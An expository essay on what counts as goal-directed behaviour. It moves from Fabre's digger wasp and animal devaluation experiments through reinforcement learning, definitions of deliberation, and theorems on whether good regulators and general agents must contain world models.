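| The Peckhams | One *Sphex ichneumonea*, on three days | Changed after 4, 4 and 7 repeats |
| Baerends | *Ammophila campestris* | Changed after up to 20 repeats |
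| Walter Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Changed after 3 or 4 repeats at most |
| Jane Brockmann (1985) | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 changed earlier |

Brockmann's study is the most systematic. She put each wasp's prey in 15 different places in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, and finally put it back where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps kept repeating the visit, 10 broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann tested 14 wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

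Even wasps of the same species differ widely, as the Peckhams' wasp and Brockmann's did. Brockmann's results give some support to the popular story, because more of her wasps completed the whole series than broke out of it. But they don't show that the loop is endless, because she stopped after 15 moves. Fabre also stopped, after forty repeats with one wasp.

The simpler version is still taught. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps uses Fabre's test to illustrate innate behaviour and calls the wasp's routine highly rigid, though it adds that some wasps of a related species drag the prey straight in. Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to people because the wasp seems to be an agent until the experimenter takes control of her, and then seems to be a machine. In one study he cites, people stopped seeing moving shapes as alive once they could start the display themselves. The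 story also suits opposite views of the mind, since Fabre could use it to separate insects from people and Wooldridge to argue that human intelligence is mechanical too.

### Why a wasp might go back in

The second visit may do more than let the wasp inspect the burrow, so it may be useful even though she has only just been inside. Teschner noticed that some wasps go in head first, turn round inside, and come out facing their prey, ready to grab it. For these wasps, going in is part of getting into position. If someone moves the cricket, the wasp has to fetch it, put it down and get into position again. Teschner pointed out that the older reports, including Fabre's, don't make clear whether the wasps turned round inside.

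Other wasps, such as *Ammophila campestris*, come out backwards and turn round above ground. Yet Baerends could make *A. campestris* repeat the visit up to twenty times, so turning cannot be the whole explanation. He attributed the repetition to the wasp's mood. When his wasps finally changed their routine, they skipped the digging and the visit and let go of the caterpillar only long enough to turn round.

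Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to another problem, since prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites might be another reason to check the nest, but this is less convincing when the wasp was inside a few seconds ago, although a parasite could slip in while she fetches the cricket.

Repeating the visit may also take little time compared with the time lost to the mistakes it prevents. Suppose going in again takes 10 seconds, and a stuck or spoiled cricket means another hour of hunting. The extra visit is then worthwhile if it prevents such a loss more than once in 360 times. These numbers are invented, but they show how a wasp could do well by always going in, as long as her prey rarely moves forty times in a row.

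Prey does sometimes move when no experimenter has touched it. Brockmann listed six natural reasons why it might be missing when the wasp comes out. On sandy slopes, caterpillars often slide away. Teschner watched one wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times because she couldn't turn round and grab it fast enough. On the seventh attempt, she seized it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a point above the entrance, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

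### What the repetition shows

Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp put it back in the same place each time. Nagel called this kind of compensation for disturbances persistence, and it is one of his two marks of a goal-directed system. The story is therefore odd evidence that the wasp has no goal in the broad sense, since it shows at least that she reliably gets her prey to the threshold of her burrow.

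Fabre's wasp did lack plasticity, Nagel's other mark of goal-directed behaviour. If she had an inner state that represented "cricket in the burrow" and could choose any available means of achieving that goal, she should have pulled the cricket straight in. She failed to do so in forty attempts, which is evidence that she was following a sequence in which each step triggers the next. The sequence normally ends with the cricket in the burrow, but that could be an implicit goal that nothing in the wasp represents. In this respect, the philosophers who used the story seem to have been right about some wasps.

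However, a creature can follow a fixed sequence and still represent the goal. A driver who stalls on a hill may repeat the whole starting routine, including checking the mirrors, even though nothing has changed. The driver is still trying to get somewhere. A driver can explain what the routine is for and drop it if it keeps failing, whereas a wasp can show only the ability to drop it.

Many wasps did drop the routine, but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem. The Peckhams thought their wasp adapted because she was intelligent, but her urge to go in could have weakened each time until the next step in the sequence took over. She needed four repeats on the first day, four on the second and seven on the last, so she showed no sign of having learned anything lasting. Teschner's wasp on the slope is harder to explain this way, because she handled the caterpillar differently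 rather than just leaving out a step. But that was a single observation, and she may have found the new grip by luck.

Rigidity at one step is also weak evidence about the rest of a wasp's behaviour. The Peckhams watched a spider-hunting wasp try to pull a spider into a burrow that was too small. She carried it to a safe place among clover, cleaned herself, walked about, and came back about fifteen minutes later to enlarge the burrow so that the spider fitted. They saw another spider-hunter, of a kind that normally drags its prey backwards, with a scrap of spider light enough to carry forwards easily. She kept turning round and round across the sand, as if she were trying to go both ways at once. An experimenter who had seen only the first wasp would have formed a very different opinion of insects from an experimenter who had seen only the second.

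## Telling goal-directed action from habit

Moving a wasp's cricket tests how persistent she is, not whether she performs her routine for the sake of the result. Psychologists of learning test for this more directly by training an animal to do something for a reward, then changing either the reward or what produces it, and seeing whether the animal changes what it does. An animal that works for food because it wants the food should stop once the food makes it sick, while one acting out of habit should carry on, because the situation triggers the response whatever the outcome is currently worth.

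### Dickinson's two criteria

*Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2024) sets out two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for goal-directed action in the narrow sense. The *instrumental criterion* requires the animal to know that its action brings about the outcome. The *goal criterion* requires it to represent the outcome as a goal, so that its behavior depends on how much it currently values that outcome.

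*Outcome devaluation* tests the goal criterion. The experimenter makes the reward unattractive separately from the trained action, then gives the animal a chance to perform it again.

*Contingency degradation* tests the instrumental criterion. The experimenter weakens the link between the action and the reward without making the reward less attractive. For example, a rat might at first have a 5 per cent chance of getting a food pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds a 5 per cent chance of a free pellet in any second when the rat doesn't press. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer raises the rat's chance of getting one. A rat that knows what its pressing achieves should press less.

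Devaluation works as a test only if the animal doesn't perform the trained action while the experimenter is spoiling the reward. Dissegna and colleagues discuss a honeybee experiment that breaks this rule. Researchers taught bees to stick out their tongues at an odour that signalled sugar. They then made the bees ill by having them swallow quinine when they stuck out their tongues for the sugar. The bees later responded less to the odour, but they might have learned only that sticking out their tongues had bad results.

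The final test must also take place without the reward. If a rat presses the lever, tastes the spoiled food and then stops pressing, it may have learned only from that last taste.

### Rats that stop and rats that carry on

*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early devaluation experiment by Dickinson's colleague Christopher Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats disliked it. When he gave them the lever again, without delivering any food, they pressed it less. They had never felt sick after pressing the lever, so they must have combined their knowledge that pressing produces this food with their knowledge that the food is now bad. People pass similar tests from about age two.

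Other rats kept practising long after they had learned the task, and they went on pressing the lever even when they no longer liked the food. Their behaviour depended less on the link between the lever and the food than the first group's did, although they had more experience of that link.

Habits can also form with less practice if the experimenter uses a variable interval schedule, in which a press earns food only after an unpredictable time has passed. Pressing faster on this schedule earns hardly any extra food, so the rat has little chance to notice that pressing affects how much it gets. Rats form habits more slowly on a ratio schedule, which delivers food after a certain number of presses, so twice as many presses earn twice as much food.

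Rats with a habit may still know what the lever produces. Smith and Graybiel report that temporarily inhibiting the infralimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain, makes habitual behaviour sensitive to the outcome again. Inhibiting a brain region is unlikely to have given the rats new knowledge, so they probably had it all along while another system controlled their pressing. If so, an animal that fails a devaluation test may still represent the outcome, and the test shows only that this representation isn't controlling the action at the time.

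### Stored values and predicted values

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact account of the difference. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. When it has to choose, a *model-based* learner predicts what an action will lead to and works out what that outcome is worth.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat, and its stored value for pressing the lever starts at 0. After each press, a model-free rat updates the value like this:

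new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first rewarded press raises the value to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After n rewarded presses, the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.96 when n is 30.

A model-based rat remembers that pressing leads to a pellet. It predicts the value of pressing by multiplying the chance of getting a pellet by what a pellet is currently worth. If every press produces a pellet and a pellet is worth 1, the predicted value is 1 × 1 = 1.

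The experimenter now makes the pellets worthless by spoiling them in another cage. The predicted value falls at once to 1 × 0 = 0, but the stored value stays at 0.96 because the rat updates it only after a press.

| Stage | Stored value of pressing | Predicted value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 rewarded presses | 0.96 | 1 |
| After eating spoiled pellets elsewhere | 0.96 | 0 |
| After 1 further press without food | 0.86 | 0 |
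| After 7 further presses without food | 0.46 | 0 |

The table shows why researchers focus mostly on what an animal does at the start of the final test. Even a model-free rat will stop responding if the test goes on long enough without food.

Stored values alone don't explain the effect of overtraining. After 30 presses the value is already 0.96, and another 300 would raise it by only 0.04. What seems to change is how much the rat relies on each kind of value. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, use a formula that combines them:

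value = w × predicted value + (1 − w) × stored value

When the pellets go bad, pressing is worth about 0.10 to the rat if w is 0.9, and 0.86 if w is 0.1. Overtraining would then correspond to a fall in w, though the formula doesn't explain why w should fall.

Contingency degradation separates the two kinds of learner less sharply. When free pellets arrive, a model-free rat gets food after not pressing, so its stored value for not pressing gradually rises and it presses less. The experimenter therefore has to judge whether pressing fell too quickly for this gradual learning to explain.

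Friedel and colleagues examined whether devaluation tests and tests of model-based choice measure the same thing in people. Eighteen men first learned to choose symbols on a screen for sips of chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they no longer found it pleasant, and chose again without getting either drink. Those who now avoided the symbol for the drink that matched the food they had eaten counted as more goal-directed.

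In the other task, the men made two choices in a row to win money. Each option in the first choice led to one pair of symbols 70 per cent of the time and to a different pair 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a man's first choice leads to its less likely pair, and he then wins 20 cents by choosing from that pair. A model-free chooser will tend to repeat the first choice because it was followed by a win, while a model-based chooser will tend to switch because the other option is more likely to lead back to the winning pair.

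Friedel and colleagues found that men who made more model-based choices also tended to be more goal-directed after devaluation. This supports treating model-based choice and goal-directed action as the same ability, but the sample was small, and they had to exclude four of the men from the devaluation task.

### Mealworms and the apple branch

Dissegna and colleagues tried outcome devaluation on mealworms, the larvae of the beetle *Tenebrio molitor*. They put hungry larvae in a small Y-shaped maze with two identical white branches. A larva that crawled to the end of one branch got 30 seconds with a slice of apple, which it couldn't see until it arrived. The other branch led to nothing. By the end of the first day, all 27 larvae chose the apple branch in at least four of five free choices, and 20 still did the next day.

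The researchers divided 20 larvae into two groups of 10. Each larva went into a paper holder in a dish, well away from the maze. Larvae in the experimental group ate apple and then got a drop of lemon on the mouth, which mealworms dislike. The researchers repeated this until the larvae backed away, usually after two drops. The control group got the same treatment with wheat bran in place of apple. All the larvae then returned to the maze for five trials without food.

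On the first trial, none of the experimental larvae went to the end of the apple branch, while all of the control larvae did. Over the five trials, the averages were 14.5 per cent for the experimental group and 58 per cent for the control group. The control larvae went there less often as the trials passed without any apple.

The lemon alone can't explain this result, because both groups tasted it. The larvae hadn't lost interest in food generally either, since larvae in a pilot experiment still approached one food after being put off another.

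The figure of zero is ambiguous because a larva that took more than five minutes to reach the end of either branch got the same score as one that chose the non-apple branch. If apple had merely lost its appeal, larvae that kept moving should have chosen each branch about equally often, and all ten would have missed the apple branch only about once in 1,000 experiments. So either the larvae avoided the place where they expected apple, or some of them hardly moved. Both would show that the lemon had changed the value of the apple, but only avoidance would show that the larvae were choosing between branches.

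The main alternative explanation is that the larvae had learned to associate a place with food and knew nothing about the effect of their own actions. This would be *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns that one thing signals another. The apple branch would have attracted the larvae because it signalled apple, and repelled them once they disliked apple. Smith and Graybiel note that Pavlovian learning tends to be sensitive to changes in a reward's value, but generally not to whether an action causes the reward. For example, the salt-deprived rats suddenly wanted a lever they had always avoided, even though gnawing it had never produced salt.

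Dissegna and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely. The branches looked the same, so neither had a distinctive feature that could come to signal apple. The apple also appeared only after a larva reached the end, which they think makes entering the branch more like pressing a lever.

The timing is a weak argument, because a Pavlovian signal normally comes before the food. The identical branches are a better argument, but the larvae must have told them apart somehow. If they did it by turning left or right, they may well have linked that turn with the apple. But they might also have used a trace of apple smell at the end of one branch, in which case they could have learned only about the place.

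*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a way to test what a rat has learned in a plus-shaped maze. A rat that always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm could have learned to go to that place or to turn right. The experimenter then starts it from the south arm, where it will turn left if it learned the place and right if it learned the movement. Rats do either, depending on things like how long they have trained and what they can see around the maze.

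A similar test could show whether mealworms learn a turn or a place, but not whether they know that their crawling leads to apple. To test that, an experimenter could give larvae apple at the end of the branch only after carrying them there, and never after they crawled there themselves. The place would still signal apple, so larvae that were merely attracted to it should keep crawling in, while larvae that knew what their crawling achieved should soon stop. Dissegna and colleagues didn't run such a test. Their results are good evidence that mealworms meet the goal criterion, but don't show whether they meet the instrumental criterion.

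### Is the causal criterion too strict?

Dissegna and colleagues argue that their results would be even more remarkable if the larvae were only attracted to a place, because this would show that even such attractions are under goal-directed control. Dickinson's standard rules this out, because its instrumental criterion requires an animal to know what its action causes.

Perhaps this standard for goal-directed action is too strict. A larva that heads for a place because it expects apple there, and stays away once apple tastes bad, seems to be pursuing the apple. It isn't obvious why it must also know that crawling gets it the apple. Few animals would ever need to separate expecting food in a place from knowing that going there gets them the food, because approaching food is nearly always how they get it.

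The best reason to keep the criterion comes from cases where approaching food doesn't work. Smith and Graybiel cite a 1986 experiment in which Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a moving food cup. When a chick ran towards the cup, the cup moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the cup followed it. The chicks mostly kept chasing the cup. They presumably wanted the food, and its position controlled where they ran, but running towards it kept it out of reach. It would be misleading to say that they ran because they knew running would get them food.

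The objection is right that an animal can have a goal without meeting the instrumental criterion. A mealworm that is attracted to a place only while it likes the food there is goal-directed in the broad sense, and it probably has an inner state that represents the food. But the criterion isn't too strict for goal-directed action in the narrow sense. The chicks lacked a kind of knowledge that Adams's rats seem to have had, and researchers need a way to mark that difference.

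### Bumblebees that moved a ball

Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues took a different approach in a bumblebee study published in *Science* in June 2026. They put a reward where the bees could reach it only by doing something new. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* compares the task to an experiment by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana.

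*Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes an experiment in which bees first found sugar in an artificial flower, a blue ring on the floor, with a foam ball nearby. Next, the ball covered the flower, and they had to push it off to get the sugar. In the test, the flower was on the ceiling above one of four pits. The arena was 3.2 centimetres high, too low for the bees to fly and too high for them to reach the flower from the floor. About 75 per cent of the bees rolled the ball into the right pit and climbed onto it. Loukola told Courthouse News (*Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving*) that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent.

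According to the study's public dataset, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), each bee had a single trial of up to 15 minutes. The bees had never rolled the ball under the flower before, so they couldn't have formed a habit of doing it. This rules out one explanation that devaluation tests are meant to exclude, but leaves others.

Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, and in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026), Loukola himself says the bees may have solved the first task by chance while playing. The researchers therefore made the task harder by hiding the flower.

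| Test | Bees that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Flower on the ceiling, in view | About 75% |
| Flower behind a barrier with a small opening | 16 of 22 |
| Flower in one of two hidden compartments | 23 of 30 |

Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* describes the barrier test, in which a bee had to find the flower, move the ball through the opening and get it into the pit underneath. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* describes the test with two compartments. The bees first saw which compartment had the flower, but during the test they couldn't see it from where the ball started. Of the 30 bees, 23 chose correctly, and 16 of those rolled the ball there without trying the other side first. If the bees had been guessing, 23 or more would have chosen correctly in only about one in 380 experiments.

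These results are strong evidence against chance, and against the idea that the bees simply steered towards a flower they could see. They fit what the biologist James Nieh, who wasn't involved in the study, told Prisco, which is that bees can remember a hidden goal location and "manipulate an object in relation to that goal".

Loukola goes further and says that the bees knew they could use the ball to make themselves bigger. This is less certain because of what the bees had learned beforehand. Bhambore says that they had never been trained to roll the ball. Nobody had taught them to roll it to a flower, but they had already got sugar by pushing a ball off one. A bee might grab the ball because pushing balls has brought it sugar, and head for the place where it remembers the flower. The ball would then drop into the pit below the flower, and the bee would climb onto it while trying to reach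 the blue ring. The bee could do all this without understanding that the ball could serve as a step.

Comparing them with less experienced bees doesn't settle the matter. Some of the less experienced bees had seen the flower but not the ball, and others had seen neither. Prisco reports that these bees couldn't solve the problem, while Courthouse News reports only that they were less likely to solve it. Either way, they had other reasons to do badly. Loukola points out that bees can be afraid of new objects, and that blue means nothing to a bee that hasn't learned to associate it with sugar.

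Courthouse News also reports that some bees rolled the ball when there was no reward, and takes this as a further sign that they weren't driven only by immediate reinforcement. We would also expect this behavior if the bees were playing.

Bhambore told Scientific American (*Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*) that the next step is to find out whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. Another good test would be to lower the ceiling until the bees could reach the flower from the floor. Bees that use the ball as a step should then ignore it, while bees that just take balls to flowers should keep moving it. The researchers could also spoil the sugar before the test, as Adams did with his rats' food, and see whether the bees still moved the ball.

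A few bees found another way to reach the flower, hanging from the ceiling and trying to drink from it without using the ball. The researchers counted these bees as failures and left their behaviour out of the paper. But switching routes to the same flower is an example of plasticity, so this behaviour may be some of the better evidence that the flower was the goal.

*Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* (2025) warns that insect behaviour that looks flexible may still come from specialised routines. Bumblebees are unlikely to have a routine for the whole task, since they don't build platforms in the wild. But they do find their way back to remembered places and climb on things, and they might have solved the problem by combining such abilities.

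### Passing a test without reflecting

An animal that passes a devaluation test must have stored information about the outcome separately from the trained response, and must use the outcome's current value when it acts. This comes close to having an explicit goal, although the test doesn't show what form the inner state takes or where it is in the brain. If the animal also responds to changes in what its action causes, it has at least a very small world model that links the action to its result.

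None of this requires a complex mechanism. A short computer program that stored "the left branch leads to apple" and "apple is bad" would pass the mealworms' test, and nobody would think it was deliberating.

Dissegna and colleagues write that their larvae can evaluate different options and weigh costs and benefits, but the experiment doesn't show this. A larva could avoid the apple branch because it predicts something nasty at the end, without comparing the two branches.

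Passing the tests for goal-directed action doesn't show that an animal is aware. The University of Oulu emphasises that the bumblebee results don't imply consciousness or humanlike reasoning. Failing the tests doesn't rule out awareness either. Someone who has recently moved house may drive from work to the old address out of habit. Like an overtrained rat pressing a lever, they act without regard to the present value of the outcome, but they are conscious the whole way and could tell you where they live.

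## What deliberation adds to a good reaction

Even if a mealworm can manage without comparing the branches of its maze, an animal or a machine can gain a lot by comparing its options first when conditions change. It gains little while conditions stay the same, because a good reaction can do just as well.

### Proposing, promoting and acting

In *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022) and the essays that follow it, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut divides deliberation into three parts. A system proposes candidates for what to do, promotes some and demotes others, and acts on the result. A *reaction* is the limiting case with only one candidate, which leaves nothing to compare. The definition applies to any system with these parts, even one without a brain.

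A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a goal, but it only reacts, because it never compares heating the room with anything else it might do. Only comparing actions makes a system deliberative in Sourbut's sense.

A step of *gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks, is also a reaction. The program calculates which small change to the network's internal numbers would reduce its error fastest, and makes it. Suppose the error is x² and x is 3. The slope is 6, so with a step size of 0.1 the program moves x to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4. If it also tried step sizes of 0.5 and 0.9, it would get 0 and −2.4. Comparing the three results and keeping 0, which has the lowest error, would be a very simple deliberation.

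Climbing plants are harder to classify. The plant moves its growing shoots about, and those that find support or light go on growing. Sourbut counts this as deliberation, with the shoots as candidates and growth as promotion. The plant can promote several shoots at once, putting most of its growth into a few and less into the rest. But it compares the shoots only if they compete, so that one gets less because another is doing better. If each shoot just coils when it touches something, the shoots are reacting separately.

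An ant colony is a clearer case, at least in species that mark the way to food with scent. Suppose two routes lead to the same food, with round trips of one minute and two minutes, and ten ants start on each. Every round trip adds one unit of scent. After two minutes the short route has 20 units and the long one has 10. If all the ants now choose in proportion to the scent, two thirds of them take the short route, and two minutes later it has about 47 units and the long route has about 17. The colony has compared the routes, although each ant only follows scent and lays more, and no ant needs to have walked both.

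Sourbut argues that good candidates matter as much as a good way of choosing between them. Comparing more candidates therefore isn't always better. Moss spreads up a tree more or less at random, while a climbing plant grows upwards and towards the light and rarely doubles back, so it climbs much faster. Gradient descent, which proposes a single good candidate at each step, is a more extreme example. In a network with a million adjustable numbers, the best of 1,000 small random changes would on average reduce the error only about 0.3 per cent as much as a gradient step of the same size.

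### Is the definition too wide?

Sourbut accepts that even a rock fits the scheme, as a reaction whose only candidate is to do whatever a rock would do. Deliberation requires more than one candidate, which excludes rocks, thermostats and most reflexes. But natural selection still counts as deliberation, as does a program that looks up stored scores for "left" and "right" and picks the higher without predicting where either would lead.

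The philosopher Hugh Desmond argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023) that an organism acts as an agent when it weighs several goals and nothing has settled the outcome beforehand. A judge who weighs the details of a case is deliberating, but a judge in a show trial isn't, because the verdict was decided in advance. A judge who reads the sentence off a table isn't deliberating either, because whoever wrote the table made the decision. Desmond thinks natural selection often plays the role of the table's author in biology.

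Desmond's main example is a gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches. Its inherited responses conflict, since it can't both eat and run. It may move a short way off and watch whether the lion follows, which helps settle what it does next. In Desmond's account, the gazelle doesn't need to form an intention or a mental picture of either course.

A rock balanced on a ridge may also fall either way until a breeze tips it. Desmond replies that outside forces determine which way the rock falls, while the gazelle itself determines what it does. But Desmond also admits that what the gazelle sees will tip it one way or the other, and its brain presumably obeys the laws of physics, as the rock does. One clear difference is that the gazelle responds to information about the lion, but a thermostat also responds to information.

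So whether an organism deliberates depends on whether natural selection settled the outcome in advance, which is hard to find out. Peahens respond to at least seven features of a peacock, such as the number of eyespots and how fast the feathers vibrate, and no single feature seems to guarantee acceptance. They also seem pickier than natural selection would require. Desmond takes this as fallible evidence that they deliberate. However, an inherited rule that added up scores for seven features could produce equally complicated choices. Desmond leaves open whether *E. coli* deliberate. These bacteria sometimes pause when chemicals stimulate their receptors in opposing ways, but nobody knows whether natural selection also fixed how they resolve the conflict.

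The two definitions classify ordinary planning differently. A navigation device that compares three routes to one address deliberates in Sourbut's sense but only calculates in Desmond's, because it has a single goal and its designers decided how to rank the routes. The definitions may also classify an animal that is both hungry and thirsty differently, since Desmond could say that it weighs two goals even if it just acts on the stronger need.

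Sourbut's definition is more useful for studying mechanisms. An investigator can look for candidates and for something that compares them, without first showing that evolution left the outcome open.

### Comparing in advance

An animal can benefit from a comparison it never makes itself. Sourbut points out that the slow process that produced the animal can deliberate and leave it with a reflex that looks deliberate.

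Suppose that when a shadow passes over a pond, most of the frogs beside it jump inland, but one in 1,000 jumps into the water. Frogs inherit their response, and those that jump into the water leave 1.5 times as many offspring. After 17 generations, the two kinds are about equally common. After 34, only about one frog in 1,000 jumps inland. The comparison between land and water took place between frogs, over many generations. Each frog has only ever had one response, though someone who startled it might think it had weighed the two.

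Natural selection fits Sourbut's definition of deliberation, with mutations as candidates and reproduction as promotion. But it would be misleading to conclude that selection had the goal of getting frogs into the water, because mutations aren't suggestions for achieving anything and nothing in the process represents an aim.

An observer can predict the frog quite well in its usual surroundings by assuming that it deliberates. The assumption fails when the surroundings change. If someone drains the pond, the frog may still jump to where the water was, while an animal that predicted the result of each jump could choose to go inland.

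### The price of a ready-made answer

Comparing in advance also means storing the answers, and there can be a lot of them. For example, an agent might move around a 10 by 10 grid by stepping up, down, left or right. To reach one target by reflex, it needs a table with an entry for each of the 100 squares, such as "on this square, go right". If the target can be any square, the agent needs 100 of these tables, or 10,000 entries.

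Instead, a planner could store a map of which squares connect. Each of the ten rows and ten columns has 9 links, which makes 180 in total. The planner also needs a search procedure, such as spreading out from its own square on the map one step at a time until it reaches the target, then tracing the route back.

Now suppose someone blocks the link between the fifth and sixth squares of one row. The reflex tables move the agent sideways to the target's column first, and then up or down. The agent will therefore walk into the barrier from the fifth square if its target is one of the 50 squares in columns 6 to 10, and from the sixth square if its target is one of the 50 in columns 1 to 5. So 100 entries are now wrong, one in each table. Replacing each of them with a suitable step up or down repairs the tables, whereas the planner only has to delete one link from its map.

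| | Reflexes for one target | Reflexes for every target | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 100 entries | 10,000 entries | 180 links and a search procedure |
| What must change when one link closes | 1 entry | 100 entries | 1 link |
| Work before setting off | None | None | A search of up to 100 squares |

Both kinds of agent have to discover the barrier. After one collision, the planner can delete the blocked link, and all its later routes will avoid it. An agent that corrects only the entry it has just used could collide 100 times before its tables were right, and it would also have to find out where to go instead. A rat that relies on stored values likewise has to correct them one at a time when its food goes bad.

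The planner is more flexible, but it may have to search the whole map every time it sets off, while the reflex agent only looks up one entry per step. If the links never change and the target is always the same, the table is better. Reacting without a search is also better when there is no time for one, as when a snake strikes at a frog.

This comparison understates what reactions can do a little, because they don't have to be stored as a table. On an open grid, the rule "go sideways to the target's column, then up or down" replaces all 10,000 entries. A desert ant's home vector is a similar shortcut. Adding "if something blocks the way, step aside and carry on" would even get the agent past the blocked link. But the agent could get stuck in a dead end, because getting out would require moving away from the target for a while. A planner with an up-to-date map could avoid the dead end.

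### Does a good regulator need a model?

A planner needs a model of its surroundings. Some researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must have one too. The best-known attempt is the *good regulator theorem*, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970).

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator sometimes responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome.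 If both responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator doesn't need both.

Suppose the wind pushes a boat one metre to the left, one metre to the right or not at all, and an autopilot can steer one metre either way. If the autopilot always steers against the wind, the boat stays on course and the entropy of its position is zero. Each state of the wind has its own steering response, and Conant and Ashby call this kind of mapping a model.

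This is a much weaker sense of "model" than the usual one. A reflex table for one target on the grid also gives one response for each state, but the agent can't use it to predict where any other step would lead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem. Low entropy isn't the same as success either, because a heating system that kept a room at exactly 50 °C would be perfect by that measure.

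In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, because they are needlessly complex. They concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment, but their proof doesn't support this if a model is something that makes predictions.

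Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs to any good regulator, but they use a doorstop to show that doing so can tell us very little. A doorstop has only one state, so the beliefs about the door attributed to it never change. Attributing a model to a detective is much more informative, because a detective's beliefs change with each new clue.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

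Richens and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about predictive models. They were responding partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for the set of probabilities that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state.

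They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, never acts at random, and takes its goals as inputs. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

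In the proof, an investigator gives the agent either-or goals and watches which part it pursues. Suppose one square of the grid is slippery, so a step to the right succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. The agent must try this step ten times, and it can meet its goal either by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times. Its first action shows which of these it is aiming for. If r is 6, it should aim for more than six successes, which has a 65 per cent chance. If r is 7, it should aim for at most seven, which has a 62 per cent chance. If an ideal agent switches its aim when r goes from 6 to 7, the investigator can infer that the step succeeds between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

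More attempts narrow the range. By repeating the procedure for other states and actions, the investigator can recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent. The error is limited as follows:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent always has at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.1), the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. For a rare event, with P at 0.01 and n at 51, the error could be as large as 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent might know nothing about the event.

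Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an investigator can't narrow down any of the probabilities by studying an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its first action, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would make the same choice whether two actions worked 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 60 and 50 per cent.

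Few real agents would meet the theorem's standard for every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, showed that such failures are to be expected in agents that respond only to the present state and the goal. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test the agent's knowledge of each transition separately. An agent may have an accurate model of the few steps its success depends on and a poor model of everything else. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, their limit on the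 error is about 0.04. But their procedure checks the result against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

The theorem also depends on giving the agent unlimited time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the whole state. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that for the goals in the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by making the right first choice and then wandering at random, since it will eventually reach every state. The result might fail if delay harmed the agent, as it does any real animal. An agent also wouldn't need to know the underlying world if its goals concerned only what it could observe.

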